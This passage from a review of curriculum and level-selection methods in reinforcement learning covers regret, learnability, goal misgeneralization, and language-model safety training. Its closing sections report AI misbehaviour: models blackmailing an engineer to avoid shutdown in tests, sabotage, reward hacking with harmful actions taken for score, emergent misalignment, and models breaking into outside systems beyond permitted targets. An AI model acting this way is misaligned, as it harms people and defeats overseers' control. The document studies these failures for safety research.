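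With up to 50 blocks per maze, the advantage disappeared. After about 500 million steps, domain randomization and the methods with a buffer solved almost all the test mazes nearly every time. In the two mazes that remained difficult, domain randomization and the buffer methods did about equally well, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Random mazes with 50 blocks contain enough walls and corridors to teach navigation. Jiang and colleagues point out that the original PAIRED experiment allowed the adversary 50 blocks but gave domain randomization only 25. At least part of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore have come from denser mazes.

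A designer can change the number of blocks without using any of the training budget, and here that helped random sampling about as much as choosing levels carefully did. Tobin and colleagues' experiment with textures suggests something similar, so it makes sense to widen the range of random levels before using part of the budget on a method that selects them.

The evidence for selection was clearer in car racing. Robust prioritized level replay did significantly better than every other method on 20 copies of Formula One tracks after the same number of steps. Domain randomization compared better with the other methods there than in the 25-block mazes, probably because an agent earns some reward all along the track and can learn from an unfinished lap.

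### Steps are not the same as computation

A rollout used only for scoring doesn't require updating the agent, which is often the slow part. Rutherford and colleagues timed full training runs for a simulated wheeled robot called JaxNav and for simple grid mazes, all on one type of graphics processor. In their "ordinary" versions of the methods, the agent also learns from the levels it is scoring.

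| Method | JaxNav, minutes | Grid mazes, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 42 | 28 |
| Ordinary prioritized level replay | 42 | 29 |
| Ordinary ACCEL | 42 | 29 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 84 | 39 |
| Robust ACCEL | 98 | 34 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 46 | 29 |

The last method, the paper's own, uses many steps to score levels but adds little time. Every 50 updates, the agent attempts 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, or ten million steps in total. The method keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability, and until the next round of scoring, half of the training uses levels from this set. Scoring is fast because thousands of simulated levels run in parallel on one processor. In the grid mazes, it took about 2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training.

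This would not work for every kind of agent. A physical robot cannot attempt 5,000 rooms at once, and for language models Cheng and colleagues treat generating answers as the step that uses the most compute. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that where the real environment is slow, a learned simulator could run the scoring rollouts faster.

### Choosing levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built Sampling for Learnability because methods that relied on the usual estimates of regret were selecting the wrong levels. Levels in the buffers of prioritized level replay and ACCEL had an average learnability of only 0.01 to 0.02, about the same as random levels. The agent already succeeded in 84% to 97% of its attempts at the levels in those buffers. The levels that Sampling for Learnability selected averaged 0.22 in learnability, and the agent's success rate on them was 59%.

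The regret estimate based on R_max can be wrong when an agent predicts its return poorly, as it does when it sees only a small part of the maze. Suppose its value network predicts about 0.4 everywhere. In a maze the agent always solves with a return of 0.9, the estimated regret is 0.5, although the true regret is near zero. In a solvable maze where it has never succeeded, R_max is 0 and the estimate is −0.4, although the true regret may be 0.9. The buffer then fills with mazes the agent has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues also suspect that poor value predictions cause this.

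When the program had the true success rate and only solvable levels, choosing by regret meant choosing the levels with the most failures. This worked about as well as learnability, so regret itself was not the problem. In practice, a program often can't identify which levels are solvable, and this rule then fills the buffer with impossible ones. Learnability avoids them because their success rate is zero.

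Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which it did worst, and tested it again on those. With one robot and about equal computing time, all the methods had similar average success, but agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels. Results were similar in the grid mazes. On XLand-MiniGrid, which has more varied grid tasks, choosing levels for learnability also beat domain randomization and prioritized level replay in about equal time.

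With four robots, prioritized level replay and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization, while learnability did much better. All the methods trained for the same number of updates, but on one machine a run took 25 hours with learnability and 18 with ACCEL, so some of learnability's advantage may come from extra computation.

These results suggest that choosing levels well mainly reduces rare failures. Once random levels are varied enough, selection may do little to raise average success, so designers have more reason to spend part of the training budget on it when they want a robot that seldom gets stuck.

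Most of the improvement may come from leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. Rutherford and colleagues sampled evenly from all the remaining levels, and this still beat the older methods, though by a smaller margin than choosing the levels with the highest learnability.

They also found that a buffer of 100 levels worked better than one of 1,000 for the wheeled robot, with little difference in the grid mazes. At their default settings, training uses each level about 64 times before the next selection with the smaller buffer, and about 6 times with the larger one. Repetition may therefore do little harm when the levels are at the right difficulty and the program replaces them regularly. But the smaller buffer also contains only the very best levels, which could explain the result just as well.

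Learnability is limited to tasks that an agent either passes or fails, and finding good levels by random search becomes harder as the space of levels grows. Because of these limits, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) return to regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They agree that existing estimates of regret miss challenging levels, and they propose a new estimate and a generator that gets more frequent feedback while it builds a level. Together, the two consistently beat earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

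*TRACED* (2025) corrects the estimate differently, by adding the error of a model that predicts what happens next in the level. It also measures how much training on one level reduces the estimated regret on others, and prioritises levels that are both difficult and helpful elsewhere. Scoring each level separately misses this effect and can waste part of the budget on two levels that are each of ideal difficulty but teach the same skill.

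### High regret with nothing left to learn

Even a perfect measure of regret can select useless levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm, where the agent cannot see which. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The best an agent can do is guess, for an average return of 0. A policy that always chose the correct arm for a particular maze would earn 1 there, so the regret is 1 and can never fall.

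If the highest possible regret in ordinary mazes is 0.9, a method that maximizes regret will keep choosing T-mazes forever. The agent then satisfies the minimax regret guarantee without learning to solve ordinary mazes. Choosing mazes by learnability has the same weakness, because an agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the maximum learnability score.

Beukman and colleagues' solution, ReMiDi, works in rounds. The first round trains on the levels with the highest regret, as usual. The next round excludes levels that the agent cannot tell apart from those in the first, and trains on the levels with the highest regret among the rest. Its updates leave the agent's behaviour unchanged in any situation that could have come from an earlier level, so the agent keeps the guarantee it already has. Further rounds repeat the process.

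This was tested in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and in others it can't and the rewards are ten times larger. Guessing in a hidden level gives a regret of about 19.7, while the regret in a visible level can't exceed 2. Robust prioritized level replay, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden levels and produced an agent that did poorly even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did just as well as that agent in hidden levels and always chose the correct lever in visible ones.

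Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to expose the problem and acknowledge that it has rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that existing estimates of regret are too inaccurate to identify such levels consistently, so better estimates could make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations could arise in which levels, which is hard to determine outside small simulations.

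### Generated levels that drift from the target

Searching for difficult levels can also move training away from the levels the agent will face. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid task where moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it. The agent sees only the neighbouring cells, so it does best by following moss and avoiding lava. A generator that places tiles freely will also produce levels with lava around the goal, and training on those teaches the opposite habit.

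One method starts with 512 levels from the intended distribution and trains a generative model to imitate them. The model compresses each level into a short list of numbers. To create new levels, the method interpolates between the lists of two original levels and turns each resulting point into a full level. It discards new levels that the agent never solves in its trial attempts and prioritizes those where the agent's value predictions are poor. The original levels remain in use throughout training, while the share of generated levels grows.

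On unseen levels from the intended distribution, agents trained this way earned 1.2 times the return of the next best baseline. On levels with nine times the area, they solved three times as many. ACCEL and robust prioritized level replay did poorly even on the 512 original levels, so their problem was drift rather than memorization. When Garcin and colleagues replaced the generative model with ACCEL's random edits but kept training on the original levels, this version outperformed every method except their own. Much of the benefit may therefore come from continuing to train on the original levels, which is easy to add to any of these methods.

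Unlike PAIRED, this approach requires a sample of the levels the agent will face, so it solves a somewhat different problem. It also copies any misleading pattern in that sample, which can affect the goal the agent learns.

Garcin and colleagues also tested adaptive sampling on the 16 Procgen games, with 200 fixed levels per game. A simple classifier could identify the current level from the agent's internal activity 49% of the time when training drew levels evenly, but only 35% of the time when training favoured levels with poor value predictions. The generalization gap also shrank. Choosing levels adaptively can thus reduce memorization without adding levels. In 3 of the 16 games, however, it did not improve scores on new levels. In one of these, Miner, the agent did well on the levels that training favoured but worse across the whole training set, so adding levels helped less than it did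 with even sampling.

*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a related difficulty during training. An agent's data usually shifts as its behaviour changes. An adaptive method also changes the mixture of levels in response to that behaviour, so the agent and the mixture affect each other.

### Very large collections of worlds

DeepMind applied adaptive selection on a much larger scale in XLand (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* defines a task as a combination of a 3D world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. DeepMind trained its agent on about 700,000 games and kept changing the selection of tasks as the agents improved. The agent then earned some reward in every held-out task that people could solve, including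 hide and seek and capture the flag.

They report that changing the tasks dynamically, rather than drawing them evenly, was particularly important, and that training on a fixed distribution did not produce such an agent. This agrees with the maze experiments on the value of selection, but it is weaker evidence of how many games the agent needed. Training also ran through several generations of agents, each learning from the one before and supplying new opponents, so the final agent's abilities reflect more opponents and much more training as well as the variety of games.

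*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tests how task variety affects the Adaptive Agent, DeepMind's next system in this line. It compares tasks set in an empty room with tasks spread over many world layouts, while accounting for the total number of tasks. In the empty room, performance fell when the model grew beyond about 42 million parameters. With many layouts, performance kept improving up to at least 75 million. The benefit of a larger model therefore depended on how varied the worlds were, and more tasks in the same room could not replace new layouts. A designer who compares model sizes on a narrow set of tasks could wrongly conclude that the extra computation doesn't help.

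More recent work on open-ended worlds has adopted the selection rules that need less compute. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses its levels by learnability, citing the evidence that the common estimates of regret track it poorly.

To separate the effect of variety from that of scale in such systems, researchers would have to train agents on task collections of several sizes, keep the total practice and the selection method fixed, and repeat each run several times. This is practical for grid mazes, where a run takes half an hour. For a system like XLand, each collection size would require training several generations of agents again.

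## Whether diversity teaches the intended goal

Most of the tests in the previous sections measure how much reward an agent earns on instances it has not seen. An agent can pass such a test while pursuing a goal its designers never intended, as long as both goals lead to the same behaviour in every test instance. Training on more instances of the same kind then makes the agent more skilful without determining which goal it learns. To favour the intended goal, the training set must include instances where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

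### A coin that never moves

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, so "collect the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a competent agent pursues the wrong goal. An agent that died or got stuck would also have earned little reward, but because it lacked skill.

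Training on many levels did not prevent this. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the generalization gap in the same game. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.1% of levels. But a moved coin often lies in the agent's path, and a baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time, so most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidents.

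A small change to the levels worked much better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels and left it at the end in the rest, the agents missed it far less often. Randomizing a larger share of levels helped further.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. Limited variation worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that varied training levels can rule out one proxy goal without ruling out a similar one. Moving the cheese a few cells rules out "go to the corner"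 but not "go to the upper right and look for cheese there".

### Distinguishing instances

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a theory of how many training instances are needed in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. The intended goal is "go to the cheese" and the proxy goal is "go to the corner".

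A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return more than C below the best possible under the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. So is a maze where the cheese lies in the only corridor leading to the corner, because the mouse will reach the cheese on the way.

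Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β their share once the agent is in use. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the mouse example, this means the designers nearly always put the cheese in the corner during training, but users put it anywhere.

### How a near-perfect score can hide the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, but it finds one whose average return is within some shortfall ε of the best. In their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume returns between 0 and 1 and prove that, if α ≤ ε, a policy can pursue the proxy goal in every level and still count as near-optimal in training. Once in use, that policy's return is more than β × C below the best.

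Suppose ε is 1% and α is 0.5%. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in 99.5% of training levels and loses at most the full return of 1 in the rest. Its average return is therefore at most 0.005 below the best, half the permitted shortfall of 0.01, so the designers could reasonably stop training there. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same mouse falls more than 0.8 short of the best return.

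An α above ε does not guarantee safety either. If α were 2% and each mistake lost the full return, a mouse that always ignored the cheese would lose 0.02 on average, too much to count as near-optimal. But a mouse that ignored it in half of the distinguishing levels would lose only 0.01 and still count as near-optimal. The agent could then have the right goal in some kinds of maze and the wrong one in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw something similar when they tested trained agents with the cheese in each possible cell of one maze. Some agents failed to get the cheese when it was in certain cells.

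The theorem proves only that goal misgeneralization is possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma with the same limitation, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals *may* produce the wrong one. The goal an agent learns also depends on what its network picks up most easily. In CoinRun, 2% of levels happened to be enough to teach the intended goal.

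### What minimizing the worst regret guarantees

A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in every level where the cheese is far from the corner. An adversary that looks for high regret should therefore find such levels and keep presenting them until the agent changes its behaviour. The second theorem formalises this by showing that if a policy's regret under the worst possible mixture of levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return in deployment is also within ε of the best.

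The adversary could have chosen the mixture of levels the agent meets in use, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that sees the whole level could in principle behave optimally in each one. The agent's regret in use is therefore at most ε. With ε at 1%, it loses at most 0.01 whatever α was, even if the original training levels contained no distinguishing ones.

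This guarantee assumes that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward there favours the intended goal. It also assumes that the adversary finds the worst mixture, although it weakens only gradually if the adversary falls short. If the agent can't see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, as in the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues. The guarantee then loosens by the amount of that regret.

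In the first theorem, ε is also a shortfall averaged over the training levels, while in the second it is the shortfall on the worst mixture, which could consist entirely of one rare kind of level. Getting within 1% of the best is much harder in the second sense. The theorem doesn't provide a way to do it, so a designer has to test whether a real training method comes close.

### Three small worlds

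Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. The first is the maze with the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, but in distinguishing levels the two are apart. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. The usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

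They compared domain randomization, which samples levels at random with share α, with robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which favour levels with high estimated regret.

| World | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys for their own sake | about 10% |

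Below these shares, agents trained by random sampling had still learned to do well in ordinary levels, but they pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones.

Regret-based methods worked with smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In the corner world, all of them learned the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. When they failed, it was usually because distinguishing levels were so rare that the search found too few. ACCEL did best when it was given the true regret, and it then worked at every positive share tested. Going by the published settings, the random generator in the cheese worlds produces only about sixteen distinguishing levels in a whole run at the lowest share, but ACCEL can keep one and fill its buffer with edited copies.

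The edits in these experiments could change the walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so at α = 0 there were no distinguishing levels to copy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. That version prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, which fits the theorem's assumption that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels.

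Choosing levels where the agent scores badly did not work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this by replacing regret with low return. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels in the corner world's buffer were then impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of random levels. The resulting agents did poorly everywhere.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate regret. It estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus the agent's current average return there. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 3, the agent's highest return so far is 1.5, and its current average is 1.4. The estimated regret is 0.1 but the true regret is 1.6, so ACCEL discards a level the agent badly needs to train on. This error is likely when chests are scarce, because the agent seldom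 gets a high return by luck.

The true regret is hard to compute even in this small world. Calculating it required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which nobody could do for a household robot or a language model. With the estimate, ACCEL also did worse than robust prioritized level replay, which searches less flexibly. Apparently, a stronger search with a biased target can move training further from the intended goal. Mead and colleagues designed their new estimate of regret for hard levels, such as those where the agent must find a key before it can get past a locked door.

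Regret estimates that rely on the agent's value network may carry another risk. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's value network predicted high reward near the wall at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Such predictions would make the estimated regret too low in levels where the coin is somewhere else, which are the levels that would correct the agent. No experiment here tests this directly, but the risk is a reason to score levels by actual returns where possible.

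### What this means for the budget

None of these papers studies how to divide a fixed budget, so the lesson for designers is an inference. More practice on the same mixture of levels can lower ε, since it brings the agent closer to the best policy for that mixture. Choosing which levels to include can raise α. Adding levels that never separate the two goals does not raise α or, by itself, lower ε. If α is zero, lowering ε cannot help, because the policy that pursues the proxy goal is then exactly optimal.

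The experiments give some support to the first part. In Cheese on a Dish, the world where random sampling did best, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training beyond 200 million steps. With α at 0.1%, agents trained by random sampling gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower values of α, they still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million training steps. Those methods also used roughly 400 million steps to score levels, but their total was still less than half as large. Longer training was a poor substitute for choosing better levels, though the researchers tested this in only one world.

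A designer who draws levels at random can also miss the distinguishing ones completely. The chance that N random levels contain none of them is (1 − α)^N. Here are the figures for α = 0.1%:

| Training levels | Chance of no distinguishing level | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 10 |

With 500 levels, the standard number for Procgen's hard setting, the agent would probably never see a level where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior, but with 10,000 it almost certainly would. Adding levels has this benefit even if the designer doesn't know what the proxy goal might be.

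But the ten distinguishing levels are still only 0.1% of the training set. An agent that fails all ten loses at most 0.001 of average return, so it remains near-optimal for any ε of 0.001 or more. The larger set is more likely to contain distinguishing levels, but it doesn't increase their expected share of the reward.

In the corner world, including some distinguishing levels in training was not enough to teach the intended goal. The published settings imply that random sampling used roughly 1.6 million levels in each run. At α = 1%, about 16,000 of them were distinguishing, and the agents still learned to go to the corner.

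Once the designer knows which levels to use, raising their share takes only a small part of the budget. With the opening section's budget of 64,000 rollouts, raising the share from 0.1% to 10% means using 6,400 rollouts instead of 64, which leaves 90% of the budget for the ordinary levels. Finding the right levels is harder, so it can be worth using some rollouts to search for them.

Repeating the same ten distinguishing levels would also raise their share, but it is probably a weaker remedy, because an agent could memorize those ten and go to the corner in every other maze. This would lower its shortfall on the training set without changing its goal. Using a range of distinguishing levels, with the cheese in different places, would make memorizing harder.

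### Why some proxies are hard to dislodge

An agent also needs more correction when the proxy is more noticeable. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally marks the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked each in a single layer, random sampling was fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding layers for the dish made agents trained with random sampling much more likely to learn the wrong goal, while the regret-based methods performed about as well as before. A share of distinguishing levels that is enough for one agent may therefore be too small for another whose input represents the same levels differently.

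Designers can't easily guess which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents in their mazes usually followed shape instead.

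To study how earlier training affects later goals, Brown and Young trained agents for 3 million steps to reach one object, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps to reach a second object, and tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. Training had never required a choice between two objects, but the agents chose fairly consistently. When each object was given a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time.

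The agents kept their preferences for features of the first object after training on the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned much less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the two training stages could considerably change the final preferences.

This suggests that levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may work better early in training, before the agent relies on the proxy. But Brown and Young switched the goal completely between stages and did not test rare exceptions within one stage. An experiment could test this by giving every agent the same number of distinguishing levels and varying only when they appear.

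### Safety training for language models

Developers face a similar choice of instances when they train language models to behave safely. Much of this training has used conversations. When the same model works as an agent, it can send emails, run programs or change files, and it may face situations unlike any in those conversations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should not assume good behaviour in conversation will carry over to agents. It cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

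Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in tests with fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this training had been enough for models that mostly chat but left gaps for models that act using tools.

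Their explanation differs somewhat from the one for the mouse and its corner. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from text before safety training, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In one test of sabotage, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training apparently taught the model something about how Claude behaves that did not fully extend to other characters.

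Kutasov and colleagues tested variety in reinforcement learning, starting with environments in which a user makes a harmful request in a simple chat. They then made versions with the same user message but more varied and complex instructions, plus descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. At the same number of training steps, mixing in these versions gave a small but significant improvement on the tests of harmful actions. This is the closest experiment here to a fixed-budget test of diversity in safety training. It supports diversity, but the mixture changed both the instructions and the tools, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

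In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on written examples, and the effects were much larger. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour on three tests.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with harmless responses | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with better reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
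| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looks least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it worked as well as training on the largest set, with about 1/28 of the text. It also gave the best result on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, which is better evidence of a general change than a low score on situations that resemble the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models did in situations very different from the tests.

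The quality of the answers must have mattered a great deal, as well as the variety of the dilemmas. When Kutasov and colleagues used equally varied dilemmas but skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, close to where it started. A developer with a fixed budget might get more from improving a few thousand answers than from collecting many more scenarios with mediocre answers.

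Examples of good behaviour may also not be enough to determine a language model's values, just as ordinary CoinRun levels don't determine whether an agent learns to pursue the coin. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on different documents and then identical examples could end up with different values. Li and colleagues also found that explaining the intended principles beforehand could substantially reduce harmful behaviour in agentic tests. Designers of language models therefore have this option as well as adding instances that separate the goals.

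Later training does not necessarily undo these gains. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. The researchers had expected the second stage to make the agents much less safe, as earlier work on chat models had found. The result resembles the persistence that Brown and Young found in their mazes, except that here it is desirable.

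### When every environment rewards the wrong thing

The CoinRun experiments always rewarded the intended goal. The agent earned nothing for reaching the end of a level without the coin, so training on levels where the coin had been moved could correct the agent. A wider range of environments does not provide this correction if those environments reward the proxy goal.

To test this, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 environments in which they knew it could earn reward by cheating (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). The model learned to cheat, and would also take seriously harmful actions in other simulated tasks to get a high score. It appeared well behaved where there was no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. In an ordinary safety test, good behaviour and pursuit of the score would have looked the same, just as seeking the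 coin and running to the end look the same in a CoinRun level with the coin at the end.

If eighty environments all reward cheating, a policy that pursues the score does better in training than an honest one, even though eighty would be a broad collection by the standards of many experiments in the earlier sections. Searching for environments with high regret would not fix this, because regret computed from a faulty reward is high wherever the agent fails to cheat. The fault common to all the rewards is the shared error β² from the section on theory, which averaging over more environments does not reduce.

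Such cheating spreads to other behaviour to varying degrees. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They could get the models to cheat consistently, but broader misalignment appeared only in some runs and on some tests. One model unfairly blamed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test but misbehaved much less often on the others. Cheating in training is therefore a risk factor for broader misalignment, but its effects are hard to predict from the number of environments.

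### Does breadth make the problem worse?

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to work in new situations, and a proxy goal must match the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Variety that never separates the two goals meets the first condition without removing the second. For example, if the cheese is always in the same corner during training, a mouse trained in ten mazes might get lost in an eleventh, while one trained in a hundred thousand would go efficiently to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

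Abdel Sadek and colleagues discuss this concern, citing Richard Ngo and colleagues' argument that making an agent's skills more robust without fixing its goal could make outcomes worse. The concern is strongest for the broad collections of mathematics problems, puzzles and tools in the earlier sections, because their developers chose them to improve performance and none of those experiments tested whether they also separate intended goals from likely proxies.

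Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour can be harder to generalize than skill. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that carried out tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The tasks included flying a simulated quadcopter and managing customer records. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on tasks from training, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher much less accurately than the other.

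Their explanation is that the safe way to do a task can change abruptly when the task changes slightly. If a drone's destination moves by a metre, the shortest route hardly changes, but the best route around a forbidden area may switch to the other side. They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, where in many cases the best controller can change faster with the task when it must also withstand disturbances. An agent then needs training tasks that are closer together to learn the safe behaviour equally well. This failure differs from pursuing a proxy goal, since the agent may only be imitating its teacher inaccurately. But it still makes good performance on new tasks weak evidence of safe performance on them.

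Abdel Sadek and colleagues answer the first concern by arguing that as AI systems become more capable, so should the adversaries, which are programs that search for situations where an agent's goals go wrong. Training can then concentrate on those situations. Their experiments partly support this, because the methods with better search and better regret estimates were generally the most robust. Keys and Chests is the exception, and it shows that the adversary needs an accurate measure of failure as well as a powerful search.

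For language models, people still do much of this work. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations from the summer of 2026 used to look for harmful behaviour in agents built on 14 models from six developers. Any harmful behaviour found this way can become a distinguishing instance for later training if someone can decide what the model should have done. That decision is easy when the goal is a piece of cheese, but much harder when the model faces a dispute at work or an ambiguous instruction.

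The search also misses important cases. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment as severe as that seen when its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that a model cannot solve while staying within its permitted targets. This exercise distinguishes solving the task from respecting the limits, but Anthropic added it only after the incidents had shown that the difference mattered.
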